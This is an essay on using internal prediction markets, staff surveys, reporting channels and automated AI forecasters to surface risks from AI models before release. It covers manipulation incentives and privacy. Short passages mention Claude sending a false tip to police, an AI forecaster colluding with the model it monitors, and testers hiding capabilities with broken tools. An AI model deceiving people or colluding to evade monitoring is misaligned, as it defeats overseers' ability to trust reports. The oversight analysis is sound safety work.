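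Traders earn the most by reporting honestly because later traders see each report and add their own evidence. If a trader's report is honest, the final forecast will on average equal that trader's own belief. A trader could try to gain by exaggerating, since later traders would partly believe the report, but enough later evidence would make the effect on the final forecast negligible. The last few traders get a flat fee because too little evidence follows their reports. If each trader has a separate test that is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula requires six later traders for honesty to be strictly the best strategy.

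Such a market could settle in an afternoon, but the proof assumes that traders share a prior and that their signals are independent given the truth. Colleagues' signals often aren't independent in this way. Suppose ten colleagues test a model, get a low score, and treat their results as independent. Each result divides the odds of danger by four, so together they lower the forecast from 50% to about one in a million. If all ten used the same broken tool, they have only one result between them, which justifies lowering the forecast only to 20%. The market would still pay the first trader $47.00 for moving the forecast from 50% to 20%, because everyone after them agreed. If the contract were instead settled on the facts and the model proved dangerous, the ten would lose $1,317 between them.

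The engineer who discovers the fault fares worst in the self-resolving market. If the forecast is 5% and the engineer now believes 60%, a contract settled on the facts would give the engineer an expected gain of $114.49 for moving the forecast to 60%. In the self-resolving market, the engineer loses $69.75 if colleagues attribute the move to one odd test result and return the forecast to 5%. The process that corrects exaggerated forecasts also overrides the one person who is right, so the engineer has good reason to keep quiet.

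Traders could also collude. Ten friends who agreed to push the forecast from 50% to 99% and hold it there could share the first trader's gain of $63.71 without knowing anything about the model. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. The review also rejects a 2019 market as evidence for markets that never settle on real results. That market correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientists repeated earlier experiments. Because the experiments ran late, the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, but the traders had expected payment on the real results. Srinivasan and colleagues ran no practical tests and call them the most important next step.

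They suggest a variant that would help with shared blind spots, in which people the organiser trusts trade last. An AI company could bring in six outside evaluators to trade last, give them the logs and let them inspect the test tools. Staff would then earn money by predicting what a careful outside review would conclude, and the engineer could expect the evaluators to check whether the tool was broken.

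## Traders with a stake in the price or the outcome

We have assumed so far that traders care only about their winnings. Staff at an AI company also care about their shares, their projects and whether the company releases a model. An employee might therefore deliberately trade at a loss to mislead the board, change the outcome of an event so that a bet pays off, or steer the decision that the board bases on the price.

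### Company shares

Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of company shares and thinks a new model has an 80% chance of being dangerous. The danger contract trades at 50 cents under the logarithmic rule, with *b* at 100. The evaluator would gain $19.27 on average by moving the price to 80 cents, but would lose $100,000 if the board responded by delaying the release and the shares fell 5%. Staying silent would mean giving up only the $19.27. Pushing the price down to 20 cents, to offset what colleagues might reveal, would cost $83.18 on average compared with trading honestly.

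The organiser could raise *b* to about 120,000, which would make that lie cost $100,000. But the organiser might then lose $83,000 on a single contract, and the evaluator would have to risk about $110,000 to trade honestly.

While some traders want a low price, an engineer who thinks the company is moving too fast might push it up to cause a delay. The evaluator's shares would also fall if the model later caused a disaster, whatever the price of danger contracts had been, so a cautious shareholder might buy those contracts as insurance.

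Trading can still reveal what a trader knows when that trader has an outside stake. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) analyses two people who each trade once under the logarithmic rule. The first has a stake in the final price, and the second knows about that stake. In the paper's worked example the first trader wants a high price, but the analysis applies equally to one who wants a low price.

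Suppose an evaluator gains $1 outside the market for every cent the final price is lower. The evaluator would put the chance of danger at 36% after a reassuring test result and 46% after a worrying one. An engineer trades next and will set the final price 10 cents lower if they think the result was reassuring. An evaluator with a worrying result can hide it by moving the price to 36 cents instead of 46. This gains them $10 outside the market and costs only $2.10 in expected market profit, so the engineer can't trust a price of 36 cents.

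An evaluator with a reassuring result can prove it by moving the price further, to 25 cents, which costs them $2.98 on average. The same move would cost someone with a worrying result $10.31, which is more than the $10 they stand to gain. The engineer can therefore conclude from a price of 25 cents that the result was reassuring, and then set the final price correctly.

This works whenever a trader with the favourable result is willing to push the price at least as far as one with the unfavourable result, which is always true if the two traders' signals are independent. Even then, other equilibria may exist in which the evaluator reveals little or nothing.

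The size of the stake is a bigger obstacle. If hiding a worrying result were worth $100,000 and *b* were still 100, an evaluator with a reassuring result would have to push the price so close to zero that they would lose about $217,000 if the model proved dangerous. Few employees would risk that much to convince other traders that their result was reassuring.

The proof also fails if the engineer doesn't know whether the evaluator has a stake. An evaluator without shares would honestly move the price to 36 cents after a reassuring result, and an evaluator with shares could make the same trade after a worrying one. Chen, Gao and colleagues show that if the stake is large enough, some information is lost in every equilibrium. So the organiser has a reason to tell traders who holds shares, but this conflicts with letting staff trade anonymously to protect them from angry managers.

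Another approach is to offset the stake. Boutilier (2012) designs payments that, combined with an expert's interest in a decision, make honest reporting the expert's best strategy. A company could, for example, promise to cover the evaluator's losses if the board delays the release. But it would have to know how much each trader stood to lose, and paying every shareholder on the staff would be expensive.

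### Manipulators in experiments

Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a political party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts in a prediction market, hoping a higher price would influence voters. The effect on the price was temporary.

One reason such efforts fade is that traders who correct the price profit from the manipulator's losses. If the right price is 80 cents and a manipulator has pushed it to 20, the next informed trader can expect to gain $83.18 by correcting it, compared with $19.27 if the price had stayed at 50 cents. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. In the paper's model, other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are about this, the more they can earn from good information, so they gather more of it.

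Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found some support for this view in the laboratory. They gave half the traders a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that some traders had this bonus, but not which ones. The traders with the bonus tried to raise prices, but the others countered by accepting lower ones, and prices were as accurate as they were without the bonus.

That defence works only if somebody else knows the price is wrong. If only one evaluator has seen the test score, colleagues have little basis for correcting the evaluator's trade. Other laboratory results are also less reassuring. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, added forecasters who watched the market without trading. With manipulators present, prices carried no information, and inexperienced forecasters tended towards the wrong answer.

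*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studies what decision-makers do with prices they may not trust. The experiment had 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders and four managers. As in some of Plott and Sunder's markets, each trader could rule out one of three states, and there was a security for each state. The managers watched the prices and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched another state, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo.

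In some rounds, two traders were manipulators, who would each earn 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state the two knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone knew which rounds had manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| Round | Highest price identified the true state | Votes that followed the highest price |
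|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but others only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

Suspicion of manipulation hurt the managers' decisions even when it was groundless. In the second row, prices were as good a guide as in the first, but the managers' votes earned only 237 points on average, while always backing the highest price would have earned 374. With manipulators present, the managers' votes earned less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market, although backing the highest price would still have earned more than 100 on average.

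The managers could have done better by checking how far the highest price was above the next. In rounds with manipulators where it was at least four times the next, the highest price indicated the correct outcome 25 times out of 28. A board could use a similar rule, but it would first need records from comparable markets to set the threshold. The board would also be under more pressure than the students were, and if it wanted to release a model, it could always dismiss an unwelcome price as the work of staff who want a delay.

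### Changing the event

Employees can also influence the outcomes they bet on. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Staff who bet on success try to improve the project's chances, and staff who bet against it try to reduce them. Their efforts usually cancel out only in part, and the part that cancels out is wasted.

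When two equally cautious traders push the outcome in opposite directions, their efforts partly cancel, and the net effect moves the chance of success towards one half. In the model, a trader's incentive to interfere grows with the gap between their belief and the price. Suppose the price is 20 cents, the optimist puts the chance of success at 30% and the pessimist puts it at about 13%. The optimist's gap is 10 points and the pessimist's is 7, so the optimist pushes harder for success than the pessimist pushes against it.

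A contract on a serious incident would normally trade well below 50 cents. At that price, the model implies that traders who bet on the incident have more reason to cause it than the others have to prevent it. However, the model assumes that raising the chance of an incident is as difficult and risky for a trader as lowering it. Hardly any engineer would cause a disaster for a few hundred dollars, since they would risk prison and might hurt people they know. The model is more realistic for small choices that nobody would notice.

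A tester makes many choices that can affect a model's score, such as whether the model gets another attempt after a tool crashes, how long it may run and whether a partial break-in counts. Suppose a tester holds contracts that pay a total of $138.63, or $13,863 with *b* at 10,000, if a model scores above 80% on a hacking test. If the result is close, those choices could decide whether the tester gets paid. The market may then predict the score very well, but the score becomes a worse guide to danger. A tester who had bet on a low score could do more harm, because giving the model a broken tool would hide a real capability.

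Barring testers from the market would exclude the people who know most. It would be better to let them trade only after the test has finished and somebody else has locked the logs, when they know the result but can't change it. The organiser would lose their forecasts of future tests, but those are less valuable.

The people who settle a contract can have the same conflict of interest. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models people who trade first and then vote on the outcome. If a panel decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, its members should not trade on the decision.

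### Paying people not to cause harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for payment rules under which no forecaster can profit by making things worse for the organiser. They call these rules principal-aligned.

Suppose a version of the Brier rule charges a forecaster $100 times the square of the error, and the forecaster thinks an incident has a 5% chance. An honest report costs $4.75 on average. A forecaster who predicts the incident with certainty and then causes it pays nothing, which saves $4.75. Suppose the organiser adds a $100 bonus if no incident occurs. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report is still the best one. But the honest forecaster now expects to make $90.25, a $95 average bonus minus the $4.75 penalty, and would lose all of it by causing the incident.

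Bonuses are expensive because every trader who could cause harm needs one. Shi and colleagues prove that with *n* people, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the organiser on the order of *n* times as much as an ordinary one. A market scoring rule avoids most of that expense by paying for each improvement to the forecast only once, but the organiser still owes everyone a bonus.

Staff who own company shares already have a financial reason not to cause an incident. An evaluator whose shares would lose $100,000 in value if the company's model caused an incident has little reason to cause one for a few hundred dollars in the prediction market. But shares also tempt staff to mislead the board about danger, and they don't discourage a tester from slightly distorting a score.

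A position limit, which caps how much one person can bet, reduces the temptation and costs the organiser little. It works better inside a company, which knows its traders, than on an exchange where one person can open 13 wallets. But a limit also keeps honest traders from moving the price much. With *b* at 10,000, someone who may spend only $500 can raise the price from 50 to just over 52 cents. A smaller *b* would let them move it further, but would also make the price cheaper to distort. The organiser therefore has to choose between protecting the event with small stakes and protecting the price with large ones. For contracts on severe harm, small stakes seem the better choice.

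Letting staff sell the incident contract but not buy it would prevent them from profiting from an incident. But their trades could then only lower the price, which would fall to the probability estimated by the most optimistic trader willing to bet. Worried engineers, whose views the organiser most wants to hear, would have no way to raise it. It makes more sense to let staff bet in both directions on test results and to avoid contracts that pay out on real disasters.

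### A warning that defeats itself

A price can also misstate the risk because the organiser acts on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new model causes a serious incident within a year. Staff know that the risk is 60% if the company releases the model. The board will pause the release if the price is above 20 cents, which would prevent the incident.

At 60 cents, the board would pause and the contract would be worth nothing, so traders would sell. At 10 cents, the board would release the model and the contract would be worth 60 cents, so traders would buy. The price can settle only around 20 cents, where traders are unsure what the board will do. If they see a two-in-three chance of a pause, the contract is worth 20 cents, a third of 60. If the risk were 30%, the price would also be 20 cents, with traders seeing a one-in-three chance of a pause, so the board can't tell from the price whether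 the risk is 30% or 60%.

Employees also lose money if their warning prevents the incident. With *b* at 100, an employee who raises the price from 10 to 60 cents and so persuades the board to pause loses $81.09.

A lone forecaster would have a different temptation. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to change the world. Suppose a forecaster who pays the $100 Brier penalty thinks the risk after release is 10%. An honest forecast leads to a release and an expected penalty of $9. A forecast of 21% leads to a pause, after which nothing happens and the penalty is $4.41. The forecaster therefore does better by overstating the risk and triggering a pause that the board would not have wanted.

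A conditional contract removes the contradiction by refunding all trades if the company doesn't release the model. It can trade at 60 cents while the board pauses, because the price doesn't depend on whether the release goes ahead. Abaluck would use conditional forecasts both to start a pause and to end it. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. An ordinary forecast wouldn't work, because it would fall as soon as the pause began.

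But the refund means that nobody tests the forecasts that lead to a pause. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks whether a new electric car will sell. If the answers persuade it not to build the car, it never finds out whether they were right. In the AI market, an employee who wants a pause can push the release contract to 95 cents at no cost, because the pause cancels the trade. A colleague who moves the price back to 60 cents earns nothing, because the board will still pause. But someone who pushes the price below 20 cents to get a release loses money if the incident happens. The market is therefore biased towards pauses. That may be the safer direction, but it makes a high price hard to believe.

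### Decisions by lottery

Refunds can distort prices even when traders have no interest in the decision itself. Suppose the board will choose whichever of two release plans has the lower price on its incident contract. An employee knows the true risks:

| | Current price | True risk | Expected gain from correcting the price, if the board chooses this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 40 cents | 15% | $14.89 |
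| **Plan B** | 12 cents | 10% | $0.20 |

If the employee corrects both prices, the board chooses plan B and the employee earns 20 cents on average. If the employee instead corrects plan A's price and pushes plan B's up to 20 cents, the board chooses plan A. The organiser then refunds the false trade on plan B, and the employee earns $14.89 on average. The company ends up with the riskier plan because that plan's price was less accurate to begin with, so the employee earned more by correcting it.

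Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that this is a general problem. When a decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty strictly the best policy for an expert. Chen and Kash (2011) extended their analysis to decisions that involve chance, and Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) extended it to markets with several experts.

The board can fix this by giving every plan some chance of being chosen and scaling the payoffs to match. Suppose it picks the plan with the lower price nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. The market divides gains and losses on a plan by the probability of the board choosing it, so they are ten times as large if the board chooses the less likely plan. Each contract then has the same expected payoff as if it were always settled. The employee expects to earn $15.09 for correcting both prices, but only $11.42 for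 correcting plan A and pushing plan B to 20 cents. This removes the incentive to steer the decision for market profit, but an employee with $100,000 of shares at stake may still want to steer it.

A lottery may be justified when the choice is between two reasonable plans. It is much harder to defend when one option is to release a model that staff think has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If the board released such a model one time in a hundred to keep traders honest, each decision would carry a 0.6% chance of disaster. For a disaster that killed a million people, that is 6,000 expected deaths per decision.

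Lowering the chance to one in 10,000 would still mean 60 expected deaths, and payoffs would have to be 10,000 times as large. An employee who honestly moved the price from 10 to 60 cents could lose $810,930 if the lottery led to a release and no incident followed. Traders also wouldn't believe that the board would follow the lottery, so they would have no incentive to be honest.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes avoiding lotteries by making forecasters compete for a fixed total payment. If two rivals have the same information, neither can expect to gain on the other whichever action the decision-maker takes, so neither has a reason to steer the choice. But insiders rarely have the same information as their rivals. An employee who alone knows something about plan A would beat a rival by more if the board chose plan A, and so would still have a reason to steer the board towards it.

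The organiser can avoid much of the problem by basing the contract on what the model can do instead of whether it will cause harm. A pause doesn't change whether a model can break into a corporate network, so a high price can prompt a pause without making the predicted outcome less likely. To settle the contracts, the board could order an outside examination of every model whose contract trades above 20 cents, and of a random one in ten of the rest, with payoffs scaled to account for the chance of examination. Random examinations cost money and delay some releases, but they never require the board to release a model it believes is dangerous.

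## An internal market compared with surveys, reporting channels and automated forecasters

Suppose a company has finished testing a new model's hacking ability, and its board has two weeks to decide whether to release the model. Outside examiners will test it too, but they need three months. A market among staff could help the board decide whether to wait for their results. The examiners will run their tests whatever the board decides, so every contract will settle and the organiser won't need refunds or lotteries.

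Sixty employees who trained, tested or secured the model may trade, but the examiners and the executives in charge of the launch may not. Trading opens only after somebody outside the test team has locked the logs. The traders see every price so that they can learn from each other. The board also sees every price, but the examiners see none until they have reported. The market uses the logarithmic rule with *b* set to 5,000.

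| Contract pays $1 if | Opening price | Most the organiser can lose | Who may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examiners get the model to break into a test network without human help | 20 cents | $8,047 | Nobody alone |
| The company's own hacking score was above its danger threshold | 50 cents | $3,466 | Evaluators |
| The examiners find a fault in the company's test setup | 20 cents | $8,047 | Engineers |
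| The test answers were in the training data | 10 cents | $11,513 | The data team |
| The company tested a different version from the one it plans to release | 10 cents | $11,513 | The release team |
| The examiners' score is at least 10 points above the company's | 25 cents | $6,931 | Anyone who suspects another fault |

An evaluator and an engineer who might struggle with the break-in contract can reveal what they know by trading the score and setup contracts. The last contract covers faults that nobody thought to list. The examiners can also miss a capability, in which case traders who knew about it lose money.

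The board promises in advance to wait for the examiners if the break-in contract closes above 30 cents. Each trader has $2,000, enough to raise that price from 20 to 46 cents alone. A single colleague who disagrees can then bring it down only to 31, so cancelling one person's alarm takes at least two people. Someone who raised the alarm without evidence would lose $759 on average if 20 cents had been the right price.

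### What the market costs and what it pays

The company provides the $2,000. Abaluck suggests that AI companies give staff seed money that they must use to trade, and credits the idea to Fradkin and colleagues. In their own essay, those three economists instead ask AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists to fund public markets on jobs, wages and AI capabilities. One method they describe is sponsorship, in which whoever wants the information pays traders to post offers close to the going price, so that others can always find someone to trade with. They don't know how much sponsorship a useful market needs. An organiser that uses an automated market maker can at least calculate its largest possible loss beforehand.

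Sixty accounts of $2,000 cost $120,000 if staff keep what is left after settlement. Letting them keep only their profits would cost less, but then an employee who knew nothing could stake the whole $2,000 on the score contract, moving its price from 50 to 66 cents. The employee would win $1,425 half the time and the company would bear the loss the other half, so the employee would gain $712 on average for making the price less accurate.

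The organiser can lose at most $49,517 on the contracts themselves, and only if a run of unlikely events happens and traders are certain of all of them. If the opening prices are fair and traders end up certain of every outcome, the average loss is about $14,500. Opening every contract at 50 cents would cut the largest loss to $20,794, but traders could then expect to make a total of $1,840 by selling the contract on leaked answers down to 10 cents, the price everyone already thought was right.

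Split among 60 traders, the $14,500 comes to $242 each. If an engineer earns $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, that pays for roughly an hour of thought. Someone with a weak clue who moves the break-in contract from 20 to 25 cents can expect to make $37, which pays for nine minutes of thought. An evaluator with good evidence who moves it from 20 to 40 cents can expect to make $523.

The evaluator's $523 would be enough for two hours' work, but a chance of about one in 950 of losing a year's pay would cancel it out. To compensate for a 1% chance, the organiser would have to make *b* nearly ten times as large, which would raise its largest possible loss to about $473,000 per release and require the seed accounts to grow to match. An AI company could afford that, but larger stakes would also give testers more reason to tamper with results, so it is better to reduce the risk to traders than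 to pay them for taking it.

Some AI companies already have internal markets, though apparently not on questions like these. The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* (2025), citing The Information, reports that Google and Anthropic have both built markets where staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), the engineer who set up Google's current market in 2020 describes filling it with entertaining questions to attract traders. Play money avoids most of the drawbacks above, but it leaves staff with little to gain except reputation, which doesn't help an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

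### Hiding who traded

*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan, 2016) points out that an employee may hesitate to bet against their own team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering managers. If worried staff don't trade, the price will be too optimistic.

The simplest protection is to have an outside firm run the accounts and pay the winnings, so the company sees prices but no names. Abaluck's rule that everyone must trade would also help. An automated market maker doesn't need the extra trading, but if all 60 people trade every week, nobody can be singled out for having traded.

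Price movements can still reveal who traded. In a market where a formula sets the price, anyone who watches the price can work out the exact size and order of the trades. A manager who knows that one engineer was at their desk at 11 p.m. can look up how the price of the setup contract moved at that hour.

Cummings and colleagues study differential privacy as a defence. The market maker adds random trades, so observers see only a noisy version of the price. The market is ε-differentially private if changing any one trade changes the probability of any sequence of published prices by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain engineer bought the setup contract. Seeing the prices can raise that estimate to at most about 23% if ε is 1, or about 11% if ε is 0.1.

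Traders can profit from the noise. Whenever a random trade pushes the price away from what someone believes, they can expect to gain by pushing it back, and they can do this for as long as the market is open. Cummings and colleagues prove that limiting the organiser's loss requires e^ε to grow faster than linearly with the number of trades, which leaves hardly any privacy in a busy market.

Their proof doesn't cover markets that charge a fee, and Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, get around it by charging each trader a small one. The fee is set high enough to cover what people could expect to earn from the noise. Someone with real information still gains by trading as long as the price is wrong by more than twice the fee.

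However, the method needs many traders. Suppose the organiser wants ε at 1 and published prices that stay within 5 cents of the true ones 95% of the time. To hide individual trades at that precision, the market must let each one move the price very little. By the paper's formula, if 60 employees each made one trade of the largest permitted size, all in the same direction, they would move the price by just over 1 cent. Moving it by 30 cents would take more than 5,000 such trades. The version with a fixed budget limits the organiser's average loss to about $90,500 per contract when nobody may trade more than one $1 contract at a time. If people could trade 2,000 at a time, the limit would be about $181 million.

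An organiser with 60 traders could instead collect sealed bets and publish one result. Cummings and colleagues design such a mechanism. People state a probability and stake some money, and random payments keep their statements private from the other bettors. But people who bet once, without seeing each other's bets, can't learn from each other, so on a question like the danger contract, the evaluator and the engineer would both say 50%.

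Differential privacy hides a person's trade, but however much noise it adds, it cannot protect the few people who hold rare knowledge from suspicion. If only four people have access to the settings of the test network and the setup contract jumps to 46 cents, a manager will suspect those four, whoever made the trade. An anonymous letter revealing the same knowledge would also cast suspicion on them. An organiser can make the group larger by giving more people access to the settings, which would also make it more likely that someone notices a fault.

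### A price without a reason

If an engineer had noticed in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises had an open internet connection, that engineer would have bought the setup contract in the six-contract market. The board would have learned that somebody suspected a fault in the setup, which it could not have learned from the break-in contract alone. But it would not have known that the fault was an open connection, or that the urgent step was to close it.

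This is a serious weakness because the board usually needs to know what to fix. Abaluck concedes a similar point about forecasts of disaster, which can show that some action is needed without showing which action. The Asterisk essay finds that people who look up forecasts also want explanations and a chance to ask follow-up questions. It adds that public markets monitor known risks well but seldom detect new ones, because a story must already be big to attract traders.

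Other methods would have given the board different parts of what the engineer knew:

| | Probability | Reason | Document | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal market** | Yes | Only the type of fault, if somebody listed it | No | Hidden, but colleagues may guess |
| **Staff survey** | Yes, if the answers are precise enough | If the survey asks | No | Often known to the company |
| **Reporting channel** | Rarely | Yes | Often | The employee may withhold it |
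| **Automated forecaster** | Yes | In a sealed record for regulators | It reads the company's own | No informant needed |

The market's advantage is that employees can use it to express weak suspicions. An employee who thinks there is a 30% chance that something is wrong with a test can trade on that belief, but would probably feel foolish reporting it. The outside firm that runs the accounts could also let traders leave notes for the board, which could then use the price to judge how seriously to take them.

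### Staff surveys

AI companies already ask staff what their models can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic treats that ability as dangerous because very fast progress, such as in weapons or AI, could threaten international security. The model had passed most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

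The outside evaluator METR examined that case in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and thought the survey provided little evidence. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

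Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer anyway. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, but noted that staff may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than on a form. It agreed that the risk was very low, relying largely on evidence from outside the report.

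The next survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. Of 18 respondents, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. This time the company didn't question anyone further, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. If the other 13 respondents put the chance anywhere between zero and just under 50%, the average of all 18 answers could be as low as 17% or as high as 53%. A market price would have narrowed that range. But the survey showed that one person was already convinced, which a price would not have shown. Staff also gave reasons for their answers, for example that the model was poor at managing vague, week-long tasks and at checking its work.

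People who answer a survey lose no money if they are wrong. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR says it suspects those estimates were too high, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026. METR's own trials had already made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

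Most of these faults are easy to fix. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for chances below 1% or a box where respondents can enter any percentage. A company could also pay respondents under the Brier rule once the examiners had reported, and keep their names from managers. (*Claude at Work*, an Anthropic staff survey on how employees use AI, asks for the respondent's name in its first question.) If 60 people spent ten minutes each on such a survey, it would cost about $2,500 of their time. But it would miss much the same information as the market, because an engineer who knows about an open connection can't report it on a form that asks only about the model's abilities. An open question at the end, such as "What do you know about these tests that the board may not?", might be more useful than all the percentages.

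### Reporting channels

An employee with stronger evidence can report it, and lawmakers have begun to protect those who do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It protects staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

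The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter. Evaluators clearly count among these employees, but an engineer who maintains the test network may not, and either might struggle to show that one open connection posed a danger on that scale.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 through which people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial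 and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to make staff give up these rights.

These laws protect people who disclose information. An employee whose trade raises a price from 20 to 40 cents has not told any authority anything, so a court might well decide that the trade is not a protected report. Staff who trade on evidence of a serious danger would be wise to report it as well. A company that runs a market could promise in writing not to punish anyone for a trade.

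The engineer could have reported to the board what was wrong with the cybersecurity exercises and attached the network settings as proof. If the connection was open, one report would have been enough, without a second trader having to agree. A reporting channel works less well when the evidence is spread among employees. The evaluator has only a high score to report, which the company already knows, and the engineer may not think a sound test is worth reporting. The channel also pays nothing, so it depends on employees willing to take a risk out of conscience.

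### Automated forecasters

All these methods work only if somebody has noticed something. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, although the evidence was in the company's logs from the start and software could have read it.

Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified dangers, such as a biological disaster within one, three, six or 12 months of a model's release. If the estimates rose above a set level, regulators would step in. The forecasters would run on secure machines with no outgoing connection and output only probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. Abaluck would use models from different developers, without telling the companies which ones,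 to make it harder for a forecaster to collude with the model it was judging.

Abaluck's June 2026 analysis, which uses a public forecasting test called ForecastBench, finds that the best AI models of 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Because humans had answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, Abaluck had to compare them with the newer models indirectly, through older models that took part in both periods. Models have improved since June. The Forecasting Research Institute said in October 2025 that they might overtake the best humans by late 2026, according to the Asterisk essay, whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasts.

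None of these scores came from forecasters with access to company records. Abaluck wants such forecasters tested first on events that settle soon and compared with prediction markets on the same questions. Access should help a great deal, but a forecaster could still overlook relevant records. Anthropic's own first search for incidents missed a batch of transcripts that contained one.

A forecaster also can't read what staff never write down, and if people know that a regulator's software reads their notes, they may write down less. Abaluck would respond with heavy penalties, including criminal ones, for deliberate concealment. Those might deter a company from deleting records, but they would do little about an engineer who keeps a doubt about a test to themselves. A forecaster could use the price of the setup contract as an input, as Abaluck recommends for public markets. A rise in that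 price would be a reason to search the test network's settings, where the forecaster might find the open connection that the trader had left unexplained.
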